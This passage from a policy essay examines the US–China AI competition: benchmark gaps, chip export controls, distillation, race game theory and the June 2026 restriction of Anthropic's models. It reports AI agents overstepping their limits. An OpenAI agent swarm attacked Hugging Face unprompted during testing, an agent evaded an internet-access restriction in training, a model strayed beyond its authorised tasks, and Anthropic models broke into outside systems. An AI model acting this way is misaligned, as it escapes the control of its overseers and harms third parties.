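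The gap between two models' scores shrinks when a test is too easy for both. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro within three points of GPT-5.5 on three sets of school mathematics problems, where both scored at least 96%. On an unpublished test of rewriting programs in other programming languages, which developers can't train for because they haven't seen it, DeepSeek scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Developers also choose which public results to advertise, and the benchmarks DeepSeek selected made its model look only two months behind.

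A lag of a few months can also mean a big difference in usefulness. CAISI's ability scores put GPT-5.5 460 points above DeepSeek V4 Pro, which means its odds of completing a given task were roughly 13 times DeepSeek's. On a task that DeepSeek completes half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. If a job had ten such steps, and the model had to complete every one on the first try, GPT-5.5 would finish almost half of these jobs and DeepSeek about one in a thousand.

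When Moonshot's Kimi K3 launched in July 2026, it beat the leading American models at building web pages, and Axios reported the result under the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later, UK AISI and CAISI published tests of whether models could exploit 41 known flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser. The most capable American models gained the ability to run any code they chose in 20 cases on average. Kimi K3 did so in none, and a model that only comes close is of little use to an attacker who needs full control.

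For other purposes the gap hardly matters, and a cheaper model may be the better choice. UK AISI calculated that one long run of its simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although DeepSeek got less far. Police can use last year's models to sort millions of messages by the writer's attitude. An American lead of several months therefore offers more protection against new kinds of cyberattack than against surveillance.

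The trend is also uncertain. CAISI's chart from May shows the gap widening, but The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that an independent index showed it holding steady. UK AISI found the gap narrowing on cyber tasks. Nobody has yet measured a sustained lead close to the 12 to 24 months Anthropic hopes for.

### From chip to trained model

Chip controls work by limiting how much computing a Chinese developer can do. The best AI chips depend on American designs, Taiwanese factories, ASML's machines and high-bandwidth memory, which supplies the chips with data fast enough to keep them from sitting idle. This memory comes mainly from two South Korean companies and one American one. To train a model, a developer links thousands of AI chips and runs them for weeks or months. It needs more chips for the experiments that precede training and for serving customers afterwards.

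The US government has restricted several of these steps. Since October 2022 it has required licences to send China the best AI chips and much of the equipment for making them, and since December 2024 it has restricted the memory too. The Dutch government has never let ASML sell China its most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light to print very small circuits. So Huawei's manufacturing partner, SMIC, has to use older machines, and its advanced chips take longer and cost more to make.

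Chinese companies have also tried to have their chips made abroad. In 2024 investigators discovered that TSMC, Taiwan's largest chipmaker, had unknowingly made parts for Huawei's AI chips, ordered through another Chinese company. In response, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs the export controls, issued *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which set stricter checks for chip factories. Factories must now presume that an advanced chip is restricted unless they can show otherwise.

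Anthropic cites two figures to show how well this has worked. The first is that Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia, the leading American chip designer, in 2026, and 2% in 2027. This figure matches an analysis that Chris McGuire, a former White House official who worked on technology controls, published at the Council on Foreign Relations in December 2025. McGuire compared the two companies' published plans and estimated production, so the 2027 number in particular is a forecast. The comparison also omits Google's and Amazon's chips, which would increase the American advantage, and those of Huawei's Chinese competitors, which would reduce it.

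The second figure is that America would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. Anthropic attributes it to "one study", which its text doesn't name. The estimate depends on Washington tightening its controls, so it describes a possible future rather than the present. The two figures also measure different things. Huawei's 4% would imply a ratio of 25 to 1, but Chinese developers have other sources of chips, including American ones.

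### How chips and capabilities leak

Some chips reach China through smuggling. Federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion in servers to China. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that American officials are also examining Megaspeed, a company that reportedly made $12 billion in deals for Nvidia chips, some of which may have gone to China. These cases show that smuggling is large, and prosecutors find only part of it.

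Renting chips was easier and, until November 2026, often legal. Export law covered the sale of chips but generally not their use over the internet. This allowed Alibaba and ByteDance to train their best models on American chips in South-East Asia, which the *Financial Times* reported they were doing.

The US government has also approved some chip sales to China. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25% of the revenue. The next month the Commerce Department limited these sales to half the volume sold in the United States. The H200 was not Nvidia's best chip, but it was more than six times as powerful as the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier controls. Chinese officials initially held up purchases because they wanted companies to buy Chinese chips, so the approval had less effect than critics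 feared. Still, taking a share of the revenue makes it harder for the government to argue that chips are decisive for national security.

### The dispute over distillation

Distillation lets a developer with few chips benefit from a competitor's computing. If each of the 16 million exchanges Anthropic says it lost to three companies contained 2,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process, the total would be 32 billion tokens. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on almost 15 trillion. Distillation on this scale can't replace a model's initial training, but it can supply data for the later stages, which need far fewer examples but require good worked ones that are expensive to produce.

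Anthropic wants Congress to make unauthorised distillation clearly illegal and to help American companies share information about it. The House Foreign Affairs Committee has unanimously approved a bill, and the White House has published a memo on the problem. Several leading Chinese developers deny that distillation explains their progress. The test results lend their view some support, since answers copied from another model would not alone teach a developer to run large training systems efficiently. But The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 does worse on exploits than on other tasks.

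A law would have to separate theft from ordinary use. A business that asks a model millions of questions may look much like a competitor collecting training data. American developers trained their own models on other people's writing, often without permission, and their terms forbid customers from using outputs to build competing models. Enforcing those terms strictly could hold back new companies in the United States and allied countries as well as in China. Developers can defend themselves by checking customers' identities and hiding a model's intermediate reasoning, although hiding the reasoning takes away one way for honest customers to check the model's work. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic strengthened its defences in October and that DeepSeek is struggling with such measures.

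### The rule of November 2026

On 19 November 2026 the US government closed much of the rental gap. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the aim is to stop companies from using foreign data centres to get round existing restrictions. Anyone who supplies advanced American chips to a data centre anywhere in the world now needs a licence if they know that it will provide "significant" computing to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule depends on where the parent company is headquartered, so a Chinese company can't avoid it by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore.

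"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP. To find a chip's TPP, multiply its speed in trillions of operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H200 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The threshold is therefore:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

That is 95 ordinary servers with eight chips each. It takes fewer of the newer chips to pass the threshold. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia's Rubin performs 35,000 trillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers. That gives it a TPP of 140,000, so 86 Rubin chips would pass the threshold.

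Chinese companies could still do useful work below this limit. DeepSeek reported that training V3, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which calculate as fast as H200s. The same training would take about five months on 760 chips. But leading developers now use far more computing to train their models. The rule also counts "linked data centres" together if they share work, so a company can't get around the limit by dividing one large training run among several buildings. It could perhaps rent from unlinked centres to run experiments or serve customers.

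The rule can apply to chips already installed abroad if a data centre starts renting them to Chinese companies (National Law Review, 2026). Exporters are expected to keep records of how the data centre checks its customers. The rule makes an exception for systems that recommend products or videos, and centres that were already serving Chinese customers have 90 days to get a licence. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, says some of the government's claims about whether earlier rentals were legal are contestable.

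The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the government thinks there is a high risk that chips sent there will be diverted to China. American-owned data centres in these countries are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. A Malaysian company therefore needs a licence for chips that an American competitor in the same city can import without one.

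Finally, the rule formally ends most of the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and which sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies could buy chips fairly freely, countries under arms embargoes could not, and most others faced limits, with a basic national allowance equivalent to about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips through 2027. The Diffusion Rule also controlled the export of the trained parameters of the most powerful closed models. Companies and allied governments objected, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The tiers and the control on parameters are now gone, but the United States still claims authority over certain foreign-made chips that depend on American technology.

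Early reports suggest the new rule is having an effect. Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Zhipu has delayed releases because it has less access to advanced chips, and a Bloomberg report of unused computing capacity in Asia. It is too soon to tell whether Chinese companies will find other suppliers.

### The case against relying on controls

Critics argue that the controls encourage the industry they are meant to hold back. When Chinese developers could buy Nvidia chips freely, they had little reason to accept slower Chinese ones with unfamiliar software. DeepSeek is now moving its programs from Nvidia's software to Huawei's, and other Chinese companies can build on that work once it is done. Anthropic correctly replies that China was subsidising its chip industry years before the controls, but subsidies are less effective than a ban on Nvidia's better chips at creating customers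 for Chinese ones.

Chinese chips remain far behind, however. One Nvidia Rubin chip performs more than 17 times as many low-precision operations per second as Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT, according to figures in Tom's Hardware. Huawei could compensate by linking more chips, but it would have to manufacture them first, and they would use more electricity. For the next few years, the export controls will probably deprive China of more computing power than they help it create. That may change if Chinese companies learn to make advanced chipmaking machines.

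A second objection is that clever engineering can make up for scarce chips. Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with less than a tenth of the computing that OpenAI used for GPT-5, although the estimate for GPT-5 is speculative. Kimi K2.5 appeared less than six months later and scored almost as high on Epoch's index. Some of the saving may have come from distillation, and any follower saves some computing because training methods improve every year. Even so, Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, a blog post by an AI researcher, expresses surprise that American companies "can't seem to pull away" despite such a large advantage in resources.

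Anthropic answers that developers find better methods by running experiments, which also need chips. A company with more computing power can adopt its competitors' published methods and use them at a larger scale. Chinese executives seem to agree that chips matter. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. So more efficient methods have weakened the export controls without making them pointless.

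China also has many developers who can take over when one falls behind. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three American leaders with dozens of Chinese companies. But these companies must divide a limited supply of chips, and a price war may keep the industry unprofitable until 2030, according to Bloomberg Intelligence, as reported by Mint.

The third objection concerns lost sales. Nvidia's then chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in October 2025 that the company's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95% to zero. That money would have paid for research, and customers who depended on Nvidia's software would have had a reason to stay on good terms with the United States. Nvidia gains if governments accept this argument. Demand from other countries has replaced much of the lost income, so the loss of influence matters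 more.

### Did Zhipu train a strong cyber model on Chinese chips?

If a Chinese company could train a frontier model entirely on Chinese chips, the controls would lose much of their purpose. Reports in 2026 suggested that Zhipu had come close. In July The Next Web (2026) described Zhipu's GLM-5.2 as "running on domestic Chinese chips". Hugging Face's *GLM-5*, on an earlier model in the series, also credits domestic hardware. In August Zhipu said that GLM-5.3 had beaten Anthropic's Mythos 5 on an important cybersecurity benchmark, according to Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026).

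GLM-5.3's skill at cyber tasks and its comparison with Mythos 5 need separate evidence. Both government institutes found that GLM-5.2 was strong at cyber tasks for an open-weight model, and Zhipu took GLM-5.3's abilities seriously enough to delay releasing its weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* says the company first spent two weeks testing the model with selected security partners. But the comparison with Mythos 5 came from Zhipu itself and used one benchmark.

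The evidence about chips is weaker. These reports show that Chinese chips can run a strong model for customers, but not that they can replace American ones in training. Running a finished model is much easier than training one, because each answer needs only a small group of chips, while training needs thousands to work together for weeks without serious faults. A model that runs on Huawei chips may have been trained on Nvidia's. If Zhipu did delay releases when it lost access to rented American chips, it probably still depended on them for part of its development.

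### Could the lead grow to a year or more?

Anthropic's target would roughly double or triple the average gap that Epoch measured between 2023 and 2025. American controls were in force for almost all of that time. Supporters of the controls can fairly reply that smuggling and rented data centres undermined them, so nobody has seen what strict controls would do. The November rule will be a better test, but not immediately, because Chinese companies will keep using their existing chips and finish models they have already begun.

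A wider lead would also require several policies to succeed together. If Washington stops rentals but approves more H200 sales, Chinese developers can replace some of the lost computing. If it restricts both but American models remain easy to distil, followers can still avoid much of the cost of catching up. The present lead of several months will probably last another year or two. A lead of 12 to 24 months is possible, but the case for it rests mostly on what controls might achieve if the government enforced them much better than it has so far.

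## Does seeking a lead make AI development safer?

The fourth premise is that the benefits of a lead outweigh its drawbacks, and one supposed benefit is safety. Supporters of the democratic-lead argument say that a wide lead gives developers time to be cautious. Opponents say that competing for a lead makes everyone hurry. Both claims can be true, because the competition to gain a lead may be dangerous even if the lead itself would be useful.

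### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses game theory to model several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. That AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

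A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team succeeds, the payoff is 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by D. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing. If the follower lets the leader win, the follower gets 1 − e with probability s and nothing otherwise, so its expected payoff is:

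s(1 − e)

To win instead, the follower has to make up the difference in capability by cutting its own safety to just below s − D. Its expected payoff would then be just under:

s − D

The follower has no reason to compete as long as the first payoff is at least as large as the second:

s(1 − e) ≥ s − D

se ≤ D

s ≤ D/e

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of D/e, or 1 if D/e is greater than 1. Armstrong and his co-authors give the same result. Three examples show how it works:

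| Leader's margin (D) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety (D/e) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 50% |

In the last case, the follower expects 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 if it lets the leader win, and no more than 0.4 if it cuts its own safety to get ahead. Making the margin five times larger has the same effect as reducing enmity to a fifth. A wide lead can therefore allow for caution, as Aschenbrenner and Anthropic argue, and so can better relations, as their critics argue.

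Only the follower's enmity matters in this calculation, so an American leader's room for caution depends on how bad China's government thinks an American victory would be, not on how much Americans fear a Chinese one. The offers to share benefits with China that Aschenbrenner and Amodei proposed in 2024 would give an American leader more room for caution, if China believed them. Amodei's plan to gain military superiority first would probably have the opposite effect.

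Armstrong and colleagues also find that when teams know each other's capabilities, the danger rises with the number of teams. If the teams are fully hostile (an enmity of 1) and their capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the formula gives a 67% chance of disaster with two teams and 83% with five. Halving the enmity between two teams lowers the chance to 42%. If two fully hostile teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own, the chance falls from 67% to 50%. Published comparisons of American and Chinese models may therefore add to the pressure on both sides, although governments would need similar information to check each other's promises.

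### What the race model leaves out

These percentages follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. The most important omission for this question is the effect of seeking a lead on a rival's enmity, because the leader in the model has its margin from the start. If a country doubled its margin from 0.1 to 0.2 but raised its rival's enmity from 0.2 to 0.8 in the process, its safety would fall from 0.5 to 0.25. Seeking a lead makes the leader safer only if the margin grows by a larger proportion than the enmity does.

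A country can widen its lead by speeding up or by slowing its rival down. These are equivalent in the race model, but speeding up also leaves researchers and legislators less time to prepare for each new generation of AI. Export controls don't have this drawback, which is a good argument for Anthropic's choice of policies, although the controls may well increase enmity.

In the race model, the margin is the gap between the two leading teams, which may be in the same country. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are close together, a seven-month lead over China doesn't give any of them seven months to spare, because another American company could overtake it within weeks. They probably mind each other's success less than China's, but they still compete for customers and investors. The United States can use its lead for safety only if the companies slow down together, either by agreement or because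 the government makes them.

Armstrong and his co-authors count only the winner's precautions. But followers also release models, and a poorly protected one can do harm even if better models exist. In a version of the race where each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams choose less safety because they have little chance of winning otherwise. A policy that holds Chinese developers back could therefore make American developers more careful and Chinese developers less careful.

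### If nobody can control the winner

The race model assumes that a team can make its AI completely safe if it moves slowly enough. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, published in October 2024, Tegmark argued that this is unrealistic for AI that matches or exceeds people at all kinds of work, because developers are much closer to building such AI than to knowing how to control it. Unlike in an ordinary arms race, both countries lose if either builds AI that nobody can control. Tegmark would prefer each government to permit useful AI that people can control and forbid the rest. He thinks China's leaders would do this because they don't want to lose power to a machine either.

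Much of the disagreement is about how long it would take to learn to control such systems. Aschenbrenner had in mind a delay of perhaps six months, and Amodei now hopes for an extra year or two. If researchers need ten years, no lead that anyone expects would be long enough, and a country that used its lead to proceed cautiously would eventually have to choose between stopping and taking the risk. Nobody knows how to estimate the time required, so Tegmark's objection is hard to confirm or dismiss.

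Bauschard (2026) makes a related complaint in *The Race to What?*, that Amodei warns about AI escaping human control but assumes, when discussing China, that governments will stay in control of it. This isn't quite fair. In the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei says that Chinese projects would risk losing control and that, if they avoided it, they could use AI to dominate democracies militarily. Bauschard's point about what a lead consists of is stronger. Drones require factories, minerals, energy and trained engineers as well as AI, so a country with a slightly better model might still lose a war.

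### The rhetoric of a race

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and his co-author Stephen Cave distinguished the dangers of race rhetoric, of an actual race and of somebody winning it. The rhetoric alone can do damage, because people who believe they are in a race tend to regard safety rules and public consultation as delays. Foreign governments that hear it may decide that they have to race too.

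In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that there was little evidence of a Chinese government race towards superhuman AI of the kind American companies described. Some American writers who favour competition partly agree. *The Bitter Lessons*, published in Hyperdimensional by a writer who worked on the Trump administration's *Winning the Race* plan, calls "race" an "especially inapt metaphor" because nobody knows where the finish line is. He argues that the American economy has become a large bet on very powerful AI, and that China understands the competition quite differently. He still thinks it is probably better to arrive first.

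Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes China's plan as "fast follow". China would accept models one or two years behind America's for about a decade while it developed its own chip industry. It would use those models in robots, drones and factories, where its manufacturers are strong. If this is right, an American rush towards more powerful models would do little about the competition China is preparing for. However, Chinese developers don't all share their government's priorities, and DeepSeek says it is trying to build human-level AI.

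Supporters of a lead reply that the competition is real whatever people call it. Bauschard himself agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. Amodei rejects the idea that Anthropic is racing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) describes a "race to the top", where a successful company adopts good safety practices and its competitors copy them to attract staff and customers. Amodei tells new employees to explain to the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them to choose Anthropic.

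Amodei concedes that setting an example works better for a leading company and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic encourages its competitors to race towards superhuman AI as well as towards better safety practices. Since Amodei admits that a company can set an example from second place, Mowshowitz thinks the added influence of leading doesn't justify the acceleration. That judgement depends largely on whether the practices that spread are good enough for the models that arrive sooner, and he thinks they are not.

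China's reaction to Amodei's September essay gives some idea of how the rhetoric affects hostility. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that a foreign ministry spokesman condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". The state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI. China's government would probably have objected to chip controls whatever tone Amodei had used. But the criticism doesn't come only from Chinese officials, as The Decoder also saw "Cold War logic" in his June 2026 essay.

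Hostile language may also make the public in democracies less willing to accept a bargain. Falcucci's letter to the *Straits Times*, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, cites a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made people less willing to cooperate with it against a common threat. He admits that the study was about the public, not political leaders. He suggests that governments start with what both sides could lose, and accepts that Amodei's case for export controls may still be sound.

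### A slowdown that keeps the lead

According to Semafor's summary of his January 2026 essay, Amodei wanted democracies to move fast enough to outpace autocracies and carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. He also opposed giving China's AI industry "a giant boost" during the few years he expected to be critical, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). By September he had changed his emphasis, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) he called on developers to slow the improvement of their models.

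Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had begun to do much more of the work of building its successors, so it might soon advance too quickly for people to understand and control. The second was an incident in July 2026. During a test of their hacking ability, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though nobody had asked them to. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

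Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each developer gives outside evaluators the same kind of access its own employees have, so they can check its training as well as its finished models. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Second, developers in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where competition law might prevent an agreement. The third step is to seek coordination with authoritarian governments. Amodei does not want training to stop, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports his condition that China must not overtake the United States and its allies.

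By Bauschard's account, Amodei thinks developors in democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. He also says that "an extra year or two" for safety research could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. But American companies are about seven months ahead of Chinese developers. Even if they used the whole lead for safety research, they would not get that extra year or two unless they first widened the lead or Chinese developers slowed down as well.

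ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that Chinese developers rely on American progress, so they would slow down somewhat if American developers did, even without an agreement. It cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the leading American developers have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese developers. That should put the Americans roughly 13 months ahead, but Chinese developers close about half of that gap through distillation, which means training their models on the outputs of American ones. They also save money by waiting for training data to get cheaper and for American companies to show which methods work. Chinese developers would therefore progress more slowly if American companies released less for them to learn from.

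On this reasoning, if American companies held each new model back for an extra six months, the balance might hardly change. Limits on the compute that American companies could use, or on AI's role in AI research, would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it. These estimates are based on little evidence, especially about distillation. Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%. If that lasts, the lead should grow, but Chinese progress will depend less on American releases, so an American slowdown will do less to slow China.

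Delaying releases also has limited benefits. As ChinaTalk points out, a delay gives testers more time but doesn't slow the growth of capabilities, because companies can keep improving their models and using them internally. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing, so a later release date would not have prevented the attack. Limits that address the dangers from unreleased models would reduce the lead more.

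Some people think any slowdown is too risky. According to KPBS, Trump dismissed calls for government action as part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China get ahead. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) takes a similar view. Astral Codex Ten disagrees. It estimates that the American advantage in compute is about tenfold, equivalent to one or two years of progress, and argues that safety rules have too small an effect by comparison to decide who wins. This argument is persuasive for testing rules, but less so for a deliberate year-long slowdown.

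In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to the person making the proposal. He agrees that commercial competition is dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning and preparing to go public. A general slowdown would help preserve its position. In November Amodei partly met this objection by proposing a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and set speed limits to stop AI from taking over its own development. Such a law would bind every American developer, including Anthropic, and would address the problem that no company can safely slow down alone.

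### What the companies did with their time

In August 2026 OpenAI said it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. On 3 September it began releasing its new model, GPT-6 Astra. Later that month the company announced a wider pause covering its most capable models, after an agent got round a restriction on internet access during training. The *Wall Street Journal* then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised tasks in internal tests.

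Anthropic also slowed some of its work. Its models had broken into three organisations' systems during badly configured tests, and in August it said it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused riskier kinds of training for several weeks. But it launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei's call for a slowdown. The launch is consistent with his essay, which asked for a slower pace and not a halt, and it shows that "pacing" still allows much ordinary competition.

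Leading companies will give up some time for safety, but most of the known pauses lasted weeks and came after something had gone wrong. Supporters of a lead hope that developers will use it to find problems before they cause harm.

It is also doubtful that the companies paused because they were ahead. According to Karpf, Anthropic was beating OpenAI at the time, so OpenAI paused without a clear lead over its main competitor. Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta, which was further behind, had also delayed a model over safety and security concerns. Fear of another accident, of regulators or of losing customers may explain these decisions better than a lead does.

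Anthropic's rules provide better evidence for the supporters' theory. In February 2026 the company rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out when it will hold back a model. It dropped a promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. A leader behaves the same way in the race model. The change also means that a close race can lead even a company founded to take safety promises seriously to drop one.

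Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had repeatedly given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead to act on its principles. Outsiders can't easily measure what it gave up. Mowshowitz, who follows the company closely, thinks it sometimes, but not always, accepts a near-term disadvantage to do the right thing.

### Are Chinese developers less careful?

Amodei says that projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would run the risks that American companies are "carefully preventing". The worst known incidents of 2026 happened at American companies. That may only mean American companies disclose more, since a Chinese developer could have had a similar accident without telling anyone.

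Developers in the two countries differ in what they publish about safety. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that Tegmark leads, asked independent experts to grade eight developers on safety in December 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba, got a D or worse, but so did the American companies Meta and xAI. Companies get credit for publishing policies and test results, so one that tests carefully but publishes little will do badly.

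Chinese researchers have published serious safety tests. In September 2025 DeepSeek reported safety results for R1 in the journal *Nature*. It rated the model's safety as moderate, roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and better with an added filter on its answers. DeepSeek had released the weights eight months earlier, and anyone can run them without the filter. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory tested Chinese and foreign models for dangerous abilities such as cyberattack, deception and copying themselves, and found that none had crossed its limits for unacceptable risk. Zhipu's delay in releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 is a more recent sign of caution.

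On the other side, Moonshot's Kimi K3 attempted exploits for British and American testers despite its safeguards. ChinaTalk says there is evidence that Chinese developers tend to rush their models out, while Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models internal for months. Part of that delay is for safety testing, though the companies also benefit from using the models before anyone else can.

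The difference may have more to do with being behind than with nationality. Meta and xAI trailed the leading American developers and received grades much like those of the Chinese companies. Companies that are behind have fewer resources for testing and more reason to hurry, as the weaker teams do in the race model. Eight companies are too few to settle this, and the leaders may be more careful for other reasons, such as their founders' beliefs. But if being behind is an important cause, a longer American lead will not make Chinese developers more careful, and Americans will still be exposed to the models those developers release.

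## Who outside the United States may use its best models?

People in most countries can use American frontier models, but only while the provider and the US government allow it. In June 2026 the government ordered Anthropic to deny all foreigners access to its two newest models, with no exception for allies. The order lasted 18 days. The government also encourages foreigners to buy more American AI, and some of its favoured partners are Persian Gulf monarchies. Exclusion is one of the drawbacks in the fourth premise, and the choice of partners affects whether "allied democracies" accurately describes the group that would benefit.

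### Access in tiers

Anthropic was already limiting access to its best models before the government intervened. In April 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners, under a programme called Project Glasswing, to help them defend their systems against hackers. It later extended access to institutions in fifteen countries. Canada's government got access in early June, as Rieger (2026) reported in *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models puts control over AI*.

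On 9 June Anthropic released a newer model in two versions, Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for a small number of Glasswing partners. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both use the same underlying model but have different safeguards. Fable 5 has classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and stop the model from answering when a request looks like hacking. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests too, because this makes it harder to trick the model into answering a harmful one. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so what the model will do for a customer depends on how much Anthropic trusts that customer.

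Such tiers are reasonable because the ability to find flaws helps attackers as well as defenders. But defenders who get access later have less time to prepare. If attackers get a comparable open-weight model after four to seven months, the lag that British testers measured, a German hospital that waits three months longer than an American one loses 43% to 75% of its preparation time.

### Eighteen days in June

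At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before any foreign person could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. "Foreign person" covers everyone who is neither an American citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so the order applied to many people living in the United States, including some of Anthropic's own employees. The Commerce Department gave the company 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026).

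Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available, so foreign partners could presumably keep using Mythos Preview.

The government acted after researchers at Amazon reported a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Lutnick gave no details of the danger in his letter, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, publicly defended the order, saying that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model and had turned to export controls only after it refused, according to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). Unnamed sources also mentioned a fear that a group linked to China might get access to Mythos, but The Next Web's *US lifts export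 controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* treats this motive as unconfirmed.

Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. It said the weakness was minor, and that no developer could release new models if the government recalled them for flaws of this size. It later reported that, in its own tests, several less capable models could do the same things, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot. If so, the order stopped allies from using an American model for something a Chinese model could do for them. But Anthropic ran those tests itself, and the government has published little of its evidence.

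Politics may also have played a part. The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic over military uses of Claude. It reportedly planned no similar order for other companies' models with comparable cyber skills, and Hegseth welcomed this order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel the company. Rasser (2026) writes in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that an objective observer could reasonably suspect personal animosity. His main criticism, which doesn't depend on that suspicion, is that even if Amazon's findings were serious, the government had no standard process for checking them or choosing a proportionate remedy.

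The government retreated in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick told Anthropic that "certain trusted partners" could use Mythos 5 without a licence. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that the partners were major American companies and government agencies, and that the permission extended to their foreign employees. On 30 June Lutnick lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government. It also promised officials earlier access to new models for testing.

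Foreign cyber defenders had to wait longer for Mythos 5. When the controls ended, Anthropic had restored it only to a set of American organisations, and said it was still working with the government to extend access to its other partners, including those abroad. Anthropic no longer needed a licence, but it had just lost its best products for 18 days and had a strong reason to seek the government's approval first.

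### How allies reacted

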